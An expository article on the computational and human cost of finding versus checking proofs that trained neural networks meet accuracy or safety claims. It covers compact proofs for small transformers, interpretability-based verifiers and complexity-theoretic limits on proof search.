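# The cost of finding and the cost of checking proofs about neural network behavior

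## What a certificate is, and what it costs to find and to check

A certificate of neural network behavior is a proof, or the data that completes one, that a particular trained network meets a stated standard, for example that it answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly. A certificate gives a guarantee over every input the claim covers, whereas testing a network on a sample of inputs gives only an estimate. Most certificates come from two groups of researchers. Specialists in formal verification, who prove that software meets its specification, have extended their tools to neural networks. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their answers, have begun turning their explanations into proofs.

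Finding a certificate and checking it can take very different amounts of work. A certificate that took months of study to find may take a computer only seconds to check. For a small network, it might have been quicker to run every possible input and look at the outputs. Whether a certificate is worth having therefore depends on how the total work of finding and checking it compares with the work of running every input.

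### Networks and claims about them

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed factors called weights and adds the results. It then usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. On the inputs 2 and 1, the first node computes 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The next two nodes multiply that 1 by −2 and by 1, which gives −2 and 1, and the rule changes the −2 to 0. The output node adds the first value to twice the second and gets 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

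During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody picks the individual values, so nobody can simply read off what a network of any size will do. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and a claim about the network becomes a mathematical statement about one specific function.

Some of these statements have one-line proofs. The tiny network's output is a sum of two nonnegative quantities with positive weights, so it can never be −1 or lower. This argument covers infinitely many inputs at once. Larger networks rarely allow such a simple proof, because positive and negative contributions mix at every layer.

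Many claims of interest concern how often a network is right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on a network's average score over a set of inputs. Such a bound can be valid but loose, meaning well below the true average. For example, a valid proof might guarantee that a network is right on at least 70% of inputs when it is actually right on 99.9% of them.

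Gross and colleagues' test case is a network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It is a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, with only one layer and 8,320 weights. It has 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained it on 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and repeated the training from 151 different random starts. The resulting networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average, and so wrong on roughly 13,000 inputs each. A test on 1,000 random inputs would find fewer than one of these errors on average.

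### The two extreme proofs

Brute force means running the network on every input that the claim covers and recording the results. The record is a proof, and the bound is exact. For the four-number network, this takes about 2^47 (about 140 trillion) floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Jason Gross, the lead researcher, said in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this is about a minute of computing.

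The computation needed to check every input grows quickly with input length. Each additional number multiplies the possible inputs by 64, so a five-number version has over a billion. For twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate 2^148 FLOPs, about 2^70 times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The growth is even faster for a language model. Its vocabulary might hold 50,000 words and word fragments, and each one added to the input multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,000.

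The empty proof is at the other end. It shows only that the network is right on at least 0% of inputs, which is true of any network by definition and takes no computation to establish.

A straight line joins the two. If the network is run on half of the inputs and is right on all of them, its accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 50%. Anyone can reach a point on this line without understanding the network. A certificate is interesting when it lies above the line, because it then gives a higher bound than checking inputs one at a time would with the same amount of computing. Gross and colleagues reached such points for the largest-number network by first working out how it picks its answer.

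Even on the straight line, finding a certificate can take more work than checking it. Suppose a network is right on only half of its inputs. A list of exactly those inputs is a certificate for the 50% bound, and a skeptic can check it with half the work of brute force. But without some insight into the network, finding those inputs takes a full brute-force run. Finding and checking the certificate then take one and a half times the work of brute force in total.

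### What a checker has to do

Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Together they form a proof strategy. The certificate for a particular network consists of the argument and a record of the computation run on that network's weights. At one extreme, brute force, the computation tries every input and counts the correct answers. At the other, the empty proof, it returns 0 without using the weights.

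The checking cost is the work of confirming a finished certificate. Gross and colleagues treat the written argument as negligible and count the FLOPs of the computation. They call this count the length of the proof, and a compact proof is one that needs far fewer FLOPs than brute force. In certain proof systems, however, a short text can take a very long time to check, and Gross told Filan that checking time is the right measure there.

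Several of the strategies rely on a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into simpler tables that multiply back to the original. The FLOP count includes the work of confirming that these pieces are valid and do multiply back, but not the work of computing them. This follows from the rule that a proof may contain any helpful data the checker can confirm, without counting the work of producing it. The omission makes little difference for a network this small, but the rule matters a great deal elsewhere.

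The same rule makes certificates trustworthy. The programs that search for proofs about networks are complicated, may contain bugs, and round off their arithmetic. Isac and colleagues consider it typically infeasible to prove such a program correct, so they have it write out a proof that a separate program, the checker, can accept or reject. Then only the checker has to be right, whether the certificate came from a person, a buggy search program or a lucky guess.

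The largest-number proofs do not quite meet that standard. Their general arguments are written on paper, although Gross told Filan that a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof, could handle them. The arguments also concern exact numbers, while the computation uses rounded ones. The 2024 paper leaves this gap to future work.

### Quick to check, not easy to find

In the same interview, Gross said that compact proofs are "proofs that are quick to check, not proofs that are easy to find". Researchers normally don't count the time they spend studying the network or training auxiliary tools. Nor do they count how hard it was to find any complicated string of data that the proof contains.

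We can generally expect the uncounted part to be large, because finding a proof means choosing among many options at each step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) gives a rough estimate that search time grows as the number of options per step raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible paths, while the checker follows one path of twenty steps. Real searches use shortcuts that make them much faster than this, but finding a proof still takes longer than checking it.

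Leaving out the effort of finding a proof is reasonable for Gross's purpose. He told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and became a way of grading explanations of them. The time it takes to find an explanation doesn't affect its quality, which depends on how much computation it saves and how little accuracy it loses in return. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, draws a parallel in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* with ordinary mathematics, where shorter proofs tend to offer more insight. Gross also wants a score that a powerful automated system could not cheat on, and a short proof with a tight bound demonstrates understanding however much computing went into finding it.

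The work of getting the guarantee itself includes the study, the training runs and the failed attempts, and the final check may be the smallest part of it.

The proof Gross was describing when he made that remark, for example, uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to re-express the first network's internal values, across all its layers, as a short list of active features. The proof has to include this re-expression for every data point. Producing it means running every data point through the original network and recording its internal values, which is already brute force on the dataset and would give the exact score. Gross said this step takes an extremely large amount of computation and suggested sampling as a probabilistic substitute that takes less. The resulting proof may still be informative about the quality of the crosscoder, but finding it takes at least as much computation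 as brute force, even before anyone checks it. The method also doesn't yet give a useful guarantee. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which came out of this line of work, reports that the errors are too large for any meaningful bound on a whole model.

Human labor is the other large omission. According to the same 2026 paper, the key bottleneck in earlier work was having to write a proof by hand for each model and task. Gross and colleagues say that any verification project takes a large fixed effort, however efficient the verification turns out to be. They put the computing for all their experiments at under 1,000 CPU-hours, which does not include their own time. For a sense of scale, Gross told Filan that proving things about conventional software has traditionally taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, and that expensive specialists have written those proofs.

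### Adding up the costs

Five symbols are enough to put the two sides on one scale.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | one-time cost of devising a proof strategy and proving it sound |
| f | cost of finding the data for one network's certificate, including search, extra training and failed attempts |
| c | cost of checking the certificate for one network |
| b | cost of brute force for one network |
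| N | number of networks to certify with the same strategy |

A certificate pays when

S + N(f + c) < N × b

Finding certificates for N networks costs S + N × f in total, and checking them costs N × c. S, the cost of the general argument, appears only once because the argument holds for any weights, so it also works for every further network of the same design. Gross and colleagues ran their strategies on all 151 networks that take four numbers, and then on 604 others that handle longer lists or a larger range of numbers.

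Brute force has no finding cost because there is nothing to search for. Running it is the proof, and a skeptic can check the result by running it again. The right-hand side therefore has a single term, and brute force is harder to beat than a comparison of checking costs alone would suggest.

If f + c is smaller than b, the inequality rearranges to N > S / (b − f − c), which gives the number of networks needed to offset S. If f + c is at least b, as in the crosscoder example, no number of networks is enough. For the four-number network, b is about a minute of computing, so even a perfect strategy could save only a minute per network.

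The inequality assumes that the certificate is good enough for its purpose. If the standard is 95% accuracy, a certificate that guarantees only 70% is inadequate, however little compute it takes. Lowering the standard from 100% to 95% saves brute force very little, because it must still confirm correct answers on 95% of the inputs before it can stop.

S is mostly people's time and c is in FLOPs, so they also have to be converted to a common unit, presumably money, before they can be added. The conversion rate changes as computing gets cheaper or as machines take over work that people used to do, so a strategy that isn't worthwhile today might become worthwhile later, even if the mathematics stays the same.

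When brute force is infeasible, as with twenty numbers, b is so large that almost any certificate satisfies the inequality. But the realistic alternative to a certificate is then a test on a random sample, which takes little compute and is often quite accurate about the average. The certificate is worth the extra compute only if we need a guarantee rather than a good estimate.

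## Certificates worked out by hand for small transformers

One way to find a compact proof is to work out how a network gets its answers, then prove that the parts left out of the explanation cannot make too many of those answers wrong. Gross and colleagues did this for their network for finding the largest number, writing 102 proof strategies and running them on all 151 trained copies. The strategies that rely more on the explanation of how the network works take less computation to check, but they also guarantee less.

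### How the network finds the largest number

The network turns each number from 0 to 63 into a list of 32 values and adds another list that encodes the number's position. A single attention head at the last of the four positions then computes a score for each position, which depends mainly on the number at that position and the last number in the sequence. A function called softmax converts the four scores into shares that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in share.

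The head mixes information from the four positions in proportion to their shares. The last number also makes a small direct contribution that bypasses the head. Adding the two gives a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the network outputs the highest-scoring one. "Attention-only" means that the network has no layer after the head whose nodes replace negative totals with zero.

Gross and colleagues multiplied the weights together along each route through the network. In the resulting tables, the attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever a number goes up by one, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, the number 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49 and about 40 times as much as 47. A number that receives attention mostly raises its own score as the answer, so the network attends to the largest number and copies it.

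This explanation is slightly wrong in several places. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. Position has a small effect on attention, and removing that effect left the accuracy unchanged at 99.9%. The direct contribution of the last number is also small.

Most interpretability work could stop here, but a proof also has to account for the remaining small effects, because they might combine badly on some inputs. In his interview with Filan, Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A full proof would also have to go through all the poisons that could kill the person and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them.

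### From sixteen million sequences to a quarter of a million cases

Researchers often test an explanation by deleting or scrambling the parts of the network it leaves out and checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a stricter version of this test, in which the omitted parts take the values that most harm the network's performance.

They write C for the computation in each strategy and Q for the general argument, which establishes that, for every network M of this design,

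C(M) ≤ the true accuracy of M

Q is much shorter than even the list of weights, so the compute needed to run C is a proxy for the length of the whole proof. The paper reports this compute both as a FLOP count and as a formula for how it grows with the size of the network and its inputs.

Gross told Filan that he found the strategies by choosing a length in advance. He might decide, for example, that the length should grow no faster than the cube of the number of possible symbols, which is 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 here. This limited how many cases he could tell apart. He then went through the network part by part, looking for the distinctions that captured most of the variation within that limit.

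With a cubic budget, he could split the inputs by their last number, their largest number and the largest of the rest, or by the last number, the largest number and the candidate answer, with a different split elsewhere in the proof. He always had to treat each largest number separately, because the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol.

The cubic proof checks the network on "pure" sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, in the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, the largest number is 50 and the last is 30. If the network answers 50 on the pure sequences 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, it must also answer 50 on the original.

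The reason is easiest to see if we ignore position. Pick any wrong answer, such as 49. Each number in the sequence pushes the network toward 49 or away from it, by an amount that depends only on that number and on the last one. Softmax divides all of these pushes by the same positive total, which doesn't change the sign of their sum. So 49 can beat 50 only if the pushes add up to more than zero. Let M be the push from 50, L the push from 30, and A and B the pushes from 10 and 20. The sums are:

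- for 10, 10, 50, 30: M + L + 2A
- for 20, 20, 50, 30: M + L + 2B
- for 10, 20, 50, 30: M + L + A + B

The last sum is halfway between the other two, so if both of those are negative, it is too. The same reasoning works for longer sequences, so the number of inputs to check no longer grows exponentially.

The same numbers get slightly different scores in a different order, so the proof assumes the worst order for each combination instead of checking every order.

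The computation first multiplies the weights into five tables. Three have 64 rows and 64 columns. They hold the attention from each last number to each other number, the effect of each attended number on the score of each answer, and the direct effect of each last number on those scores. Two smaller tables hold the effects of position. After that, checking a case mostly means looking up and adding entries.

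The whole computation takes about 2^25 FLOPs, or 34 million, against 2^47 for brute force. With 2^25 FLOPs, brute force could check only four of the 16.8 million inputs. Averaged over the 151 networks, the proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9%. The 4.6-point gap comes almost entirely from sequences that the network gets right even though the proof can't rule out a mistake on one of their pure relatives.

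Gross told Filan that the only insight required for this step of the proof is that the network gets its answer by attending to a single position. Everything else can go into the error term.

### What the sub-cubic proofs add and lose

The next lower limit on computation rules out any loop over three numbers, so the proof can no longer treat each value of the third number as a separate case. Gross and colleagues instead group together all the numbers that are far enough below the largest one.

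Measurements on the network they studied most closely suggest why this should work. When that network attends to the largest number, the right answer usually leads every wrong answer by at least 7 points. Another number in the sequence can raise a wrong answer by around 43 points, but only in proportion to the attention it gets. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention and raises the wrong answer by about 13 points, which could overturn the lead. A number three below raises it by about 1 point, so at that distance it hardly matters which number it is.

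The sub-cubic strategies therefore use a table that gives a distance g for each combination of largest number, last number and count of positions that don't hold the largest number. The computation covers all sequences in which every smaller number is at least g below the largest. It assumes that these smaller numbers draw as much attention as any number in that range could, and that they push toward wrong answers as hard as any could. If the right answer still wins, all of these sequences count as correct. Sequences with a smaller number closer than g count as wrong, and in the closely studied network these alone make up about 6.9% of all sequences.

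Combining separate worst cases loosens the bound further. The number that draws the most attention may not be the one that pushes hardest toward a wrong answer, but the bound allows for a number with both properties, even if none exists. The direct contribution of the last number causes the same kind of loss. To avoid pairing it with every possible largest number, the proof takes its worst value over all last numbers and adds that value in every case.

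The mean+diff trick recovers some of the loss. Suppose two quantities depend on y, one roughly k(y) and the other roughly −k(y), so that their sum is always close to zero. If we minimize each one separately, we may pick a different y each time, and the resulting bound is as low as the smallest k minus the largest k. The trick moves the average part of one quantity over to the other before looking for the worst cases. The large parts then cancel, and only the small variations get worst-case treatment. This raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same amount of computation, about 2^21 FLOPs.

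Each of the hundred sub-cubic strategies combines one of ten ways to bound the leftover part of the attention scores with one of five ways to bound the direct contribution, either with or without the trick. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102. The table gives average results for five of the 102, on sequences of four numbers and of twenty.

| Strategy | FLOPs, 4 numbers | Bound, 4 numbers | FLOPs, 20 numbers | Bound, 20 numbers |
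|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^148 | 99.5% (estimated from a sample) |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^29 | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^24 | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^24 | 48.6% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table never multiplied out | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^24 | 32.2% |

For inputs of four numbers, going from the cubic proof to the best sub-cubic one saves about 30 million FLOPs, a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The saving is too small to justify the weaker guarantee. The sub-cubic proof is useful as a test of the explanation, because a proof that uses so little computation only works if the claims about attention are close to true.

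The cubic proof is much more useful for longer sequences. Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the computation needed for brute force by 2^101, but multiplies that of the cubic proof by only 16, because a pure sequence still has at most three distinct numbers. The cubic proof for twenty numbers ran in under two minutes. The cubic proof's bound falls slowly with length, from 95.3% for four numbers to 94.1% for five, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

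### Small errors that add up in the worst case

The last row of the table shows the problem that Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle to scaling. The 64-by-64 matrix of attention scores is the product of four smaller weight matrices. Multiplying them out is easy here, but they wanted to see how much computation they could save by avoiding it.

A singular value decomposition shows that the attention table consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The proof computes it exactly and must then bound the remainder.

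In the closely studied network, the leftover scores for any given last number differ by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the leftovers are harmless. This is hard to prove without multiplying the four tables together. Multiplying only some of them is enough to prove that the leftovers differ by at most 5.7, which is still less than the effect of increasing a number by one. Without multiplying any of them, the best limit found is 97, which is as much as a number gains by being 14 larger and removes most of the guarantee. Using the Frobenius norm, a cruder standard measure of each table's size, gives a limit of 2,732.

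The four leftover tables look like random noise, and random numbers mostly cancel when added. If we add a hundred numbers that are each +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 10 away from zero. But if we haven't looked at the signs, we can only prove that the total is at most 100 away. Multiplying tables repeats this kind of sum at every stage, so the gap between the typical total and the bound we can prove grows with each multiplication.

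A more careful analysis of the noise might not help much. When the authors replaced the leftover entries with random numbers, the differences came out at about 1.3, not far from the real 1.85. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up across the layers of a network, so confirming that it doesn't means doing the arithmetic.

Filan asked why one shouldn't just multiply the tables, since this takes far less work than running every input. Gross agreed that this is feasible even in large networks, as long as only multiplication lies between the tables. If there are nonlinear steps in the middle, the proof also has to cover how those steps might interact, and the work increases back toward that of running every input. Another option is to train the network so that the noise shrinks, which changes the network instead of the proof.

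### What the FLOP count leaves out

The figures of 2^25 and 2^21 measure the work of checking, but Gross and colleagues' accounting rules exclude several kinds of work. The smallest omission is computing the singular value decomposition, which takes on the order of 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 steps, times a modest constant.

The FLOP count has a much larger omission. It includes storing and verifying the table of gaps, but not computing it. The table has at most 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 entries, and most of the gaps are between 1 and 5. The paper reports that computing the table in the most straightforward way takes longer than the brute-force proof, which gives the exact accuracy. Finding the certificate this way takes more than 2^47 FLOPs, at least 67 million times the 2^21 needed to check it.

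The authors believe the search would be very easy to speed up. A program could presumably look for the entries one at a time instead of trying whole tables.

A wrong table of gaps lowers the bound but can't make it false. If a gap in the table is too small, the check for that case fails and its sequences count as wrong. If a gap is too large, the case covers fewer sequences than it could.

Trying out strategies also takes some computing. For some comparisons, the authors pick the sub-cubic strategy that gives the highest bound on each network. Running all hundred strategies, at about 2^21 FLOPs each, takes roughly six times as many FLOPs as one cubic proof.

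None of these counts includes human work. Gross devised the proof strategies and wrote up the formal proofs, and two of his colleagues contributed substantially to the cubic proof. The group started with a version of the task that had only two numbers. Someone also had to discover the mechanism, notice that the gaps would help, and work out which quantities varied enough to need separate cases.

Gross told Filan that a proof of this kind explains how an idealized network would get the right answer and why the real network is close enough to the ideal one. The first explanation is different for every task. The second is mostly fiddly matrix arithmetic, and he had worried that his methods for it were specific to the largest-number network. He said they turned out to be exactly the same in the next two projects.

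### Networks that learned to multiply in a group

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the approach to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another has the same effect as some single rearrangement, called their product. The 120 rearrangements with this product form the group S5. The networks take two rearrangements and output their product, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Unlike the largest-number network, they have a nonlinear layer.

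Two earlier groups of researchers had studied networks trained on this task and published different explanations of them. Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. Each nonlinear node belongs to a family of nodes that together compute something highly symmetric. In an ideal network of this kind, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how that answer relates to the correct one, not on which two rearrangements were the inputs.

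Their verifier, the program that computes the bound, takes the weights of a network along with a text that labels each node with its family. It then works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the labels exactly.
2. It computes the margin by which the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealized network. Because of the symmetry, the margin is the same for every input, and one run of the network is enough to find it.
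3. It computes a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones for each input.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. On those inputs, the real network has to be right.

The labels play the same role as the table of gaps. The verifier must return a valid bound whatever labels it receives, so bad labels can make the bound useless but not false. The verifier takes the labels as input, so it doesn't have to find the right ones.

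For a group with |G| elements and a network with m nodes, the work of brute force grows as m|G|^3 and the verifier's work grows as m|G|^2. For S5, which has 120 elements, the verifier could in principle be up to 120 times faster. In practice it is about three times faster, averaging 0.75 seconds per network against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The time saved would be greater for a larger group.

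Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all with true accuracy close to 100%. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but its bound was 0% for about half. The average bound was 50.4%. This split makes sense because the verifier uses a single margin for each network. If the error limit exceeds that margin for most inputs, nearly all of them fail together.

The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 of them departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, for example, a family lacked nodes that the symmetry requires. The average bound for the other 55 networks was 91.7%. So the proof failed mostly where the explanation was wrong, and the researchers learned this from the failed proofs.

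They also turned one of the earlier explanations into a verifier, which gave a bound of 0% for every network. They caution that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound is only weak evidence against one, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and rate compact proofs as a promising way to judge between rival explanations. Jaburi also co-wrote the group-operation paper.

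Nobody knows whether the method will work for a given network until they run the verifier. If it fails, getting a guarantee requires either brute force or a new explanation.

### A nonlinear layer as a sum of rectangles

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the nonlinear layer by itself. The networks it studies add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the nonlinear layer of such networks and what comes out, but they had run the layer on every input to find out what it does in between.

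The networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, at a handful of different speeds of rotation called frequencies. Each of the layer's 512 nodes works mostly with one frequency k and has its own angle φ. On the output side, the node's angle is almost exactly twice φ. Yip and colleagues noticed that, with this doubling, the sum over the nodes looks like a standard way of approximating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each node provides one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the exact area is

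∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full circle, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, up to multiples of 59, so the layer would favor the correct answer if the rectangles matched the area perfectly.

The last step is to limit the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area under the curve. The slope of the curve is never steeper than 2, so at any angle a rectangle covers, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the angle where the node sampled it. Adding this up over all the rectangles gives a limit that doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it covers every input.

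This calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes. Running the layer on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, operations, where 128 is the length of the layer's input and output vectors. The target was on the order of the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000 operations. Calculating the error limit takes well under that.

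The proven limits on the error are loose. In the network studied most closely, the true error of the rectangles is between 3% and 5% of the typical area, depending on the frequency, while the proven limits are between 48% and 70%. A limit below 100% still gives some information, since at 100% the error could be as large as the quantity being approximated.

The limits are loose because the proof can't account for cancellation. The rectangles overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and the errors largely offset each other. Gross and his coauthors know of no efficient way to calculate this effect. As Gross put it to Filan, they understand which points the network uses but not why those points give such a good approximation. The same difficulty arises with the leftover attention scores, where the errors also cancel for no reason that a short proof could use.

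The result also limits the error in only one part of the layer's output, and it does not guarantee anything about the network's answers. The nonlinear rule equals half the input plus half its absolute value. The rectangles account for the absolute value, and the other half is linear, so ordinary matrix arithmetic can handle it. Nobody has yet combined these pieces into a lower bound on how often the network adds correctly.

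The explanation applies to most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of the 151, the input and output frequencies matched for every node. Those 100 networks use 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were below 10% for 295 of these frequencies. For those 295, the median proven bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound that doesn't use the rectangles.

Checking all 3,481 possible inputs by brute force takes almost no time and shows that the trained networks get every one right. The paper's experiments took up to 1,000 GPU-hours, plus the researchers' own time. The researchers wanted to find out whether anyone could shorten the check of a nonlinear layer at all.

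*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to replace the handwritten proof with a trained crosscoder, names only these two projects as further applications of the method. It studies language models that write simple stories. These models are much larger than any network in this section, but the paper still obtains informative bounds for single nonlinear layers.

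## Why a short proof can be hard to find

The sub-cubic proofs for the largest-number network take about 2 million FLOPs to check, but they rely on a table, and computing it in the most direct way takes longer than brute force. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, has precise results about gaps of this kind. Some apply directly to neural networks, and others concern the search for proofs in general. Almost all describe worst cases, so they show what no method can do for every network, but not how hard it is to find a proof for a typical trained network.

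### Answers that are quick to check

A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible".

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In complexity theory, "certificate" means any data that does this, not only a proof about a network. The definition sets no limit on how hard the certificate is to find.

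A standard example is 3SAT, a problem about a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list. With 100 variables, a trial-and-error search for one that works could go through 2^100 choices, or about 10^30.

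3SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and any other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A polynomial-time program for 3SAT could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP itself.

Whether a claim has a proof of at most a million lines is also a question of this type, because the proof itself is the certificate. If P equals NP, then whenever a short proof exists, a program could find one in time polynomial in the proof's length. The logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann.

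Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Many of the results below therefore come with the condition "unless P equals NP".

### One bad input, or an argument about all of them

Suppose someone claims that a network driving a car never accelerates when there is an obstacle within ten meters. One counterexample would disprove the claim, and anyone could check it by running the network once. No single run can prove the claim, because a proof has to cover every input with an obstacle that close, and there may be infinitely many.

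Accuracy claims are awkward both to prove and to refute. One wrong answer doesn't refute the claim that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs. For the four-number network, refuting that claim by listing wrong answers would take 838,861 of them.

The search for a bad input is itself hard. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a solver for networks whose nodes use the ReLU rule, which replaces negative totals with zero, and gives an argument that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions leads the network to an output that meets another set. If the output conditions describe bad behavior, such an input shows that the network is unsafe.

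Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found gaps in both halves of the argument. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the bad input as the certificate, but they gave no reason why a bad input, which is made up of real numbers, should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used a certificate with one bit for each ReLU node, recording whether the node passes its total on or outputs zero. Once these bits are fixed, the whole network is linear, and finding a bad input is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. So if a bad input exists, there is also one with a short description.

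Their certificate also gives a method that doesn't depend on guessing the right pattern of bits. A network with k ReLU nodes has at most 2^k patterns, so a program can solve one linear program for each. That is about a million linear programs for 20 nodes, which is feasible, and about 10^90 for 300 nodes. The running time is polynomial if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

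### A logic puzzle built into a network

To show that the problem is also NP-hard, one translates 3SAT into it. In a corrected form, the translation works as follows. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Three small pieces do the rest:

- 1 − x turns true into false and false into true.
- 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if at least one of the three alternatives in a condition holds, and 0 if none does.
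- ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) is the distance between x and 1/2. It equals 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1.

The network adds up the results for all the conditions. The output is "bad" when this sum equals the number of conditions and every distance equals 1/2. An input produces a bad output exactly when it is a choice of true and false values that solves the puzzle, so a program that could always find bad inputs quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly.

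The third piece is there because inputs are real numbers, and an input of 0.4 is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues' original version allowed some real-valued inputs that don't correspond to any solution of the puzzle. They repaired this in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange gave another fix.

The problem remains NP-hard for very simple networks. Sälzer and Lange first showed this in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They also showed it for networks whose weights and biases (the constants added at each node) can only be zero, one positive value or one negative value.

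If every true safety claim about a neural network had a short proof that a program could check quickly, then every unsolvable 3SAT puzzle would also have a short proof that it has no solution. Most theorists doubt this, so some safe networks probably have no short proof of safety.

### Short proofs that no fast method finds

Even if a short proof exists, finding it can be infeasible. The clearest results concern Resolution, a simple proof system that underlies most modern programs for solving logic puzzles. Its main rule derives "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a, or c". The aim is to show that a list of conditions has no solution by deriving the empty condition, which has no alternatives and so cannot be met. For example, "a or b" and "not a, or b" give "b". If the list also contains "not b", one more step gives the empty condition.

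Such a proof, called a refutation, is easy to check line by line. Every unsolvable list has one, but for n variables it might need about 2^(n+1) lines. A proof system is automatable if a program can always find a proof in time polynomial in the size of the problem plus the length of the shortest proof. The program must therefore be quick when a short proof exists, though it may be slow when all proofs are long.

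Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that Resolution is not automatable unless P equals NP. Their argument turns a solver's success at finding proofs into a way of solving 3SAT:

1. Take any 3SAT puzzle F. Write a second puzzle G whose solutions, if there are any, describe a refutation of F with a certain number of lines.
2. If F has a solution, F has no refutation, so G is unsolvable. There is also a short proof that G is unsolvable. Go through the supposed refutation of F line by line and use F's solution to pick out a true alternative in each line. The last line has no alternatives, which is a contradiction.
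3. If F has no solution, any proof that G is unsolvable is exponentially long.
4. Run the proof-finding program on G for a limited time. If it finds a proof, F has a solution, and if it doesn't, F has none.

Atserias and Müller could not prove step 3 for the most natural version of G, so they used a harder one. For a puzzle G of size one million, the shortest proof has on the order of a million lines in one of the two cases and roughly 2^1000 in the other. Even a program that only approximates the length of the shortest proof would have to tell the two cases apart.

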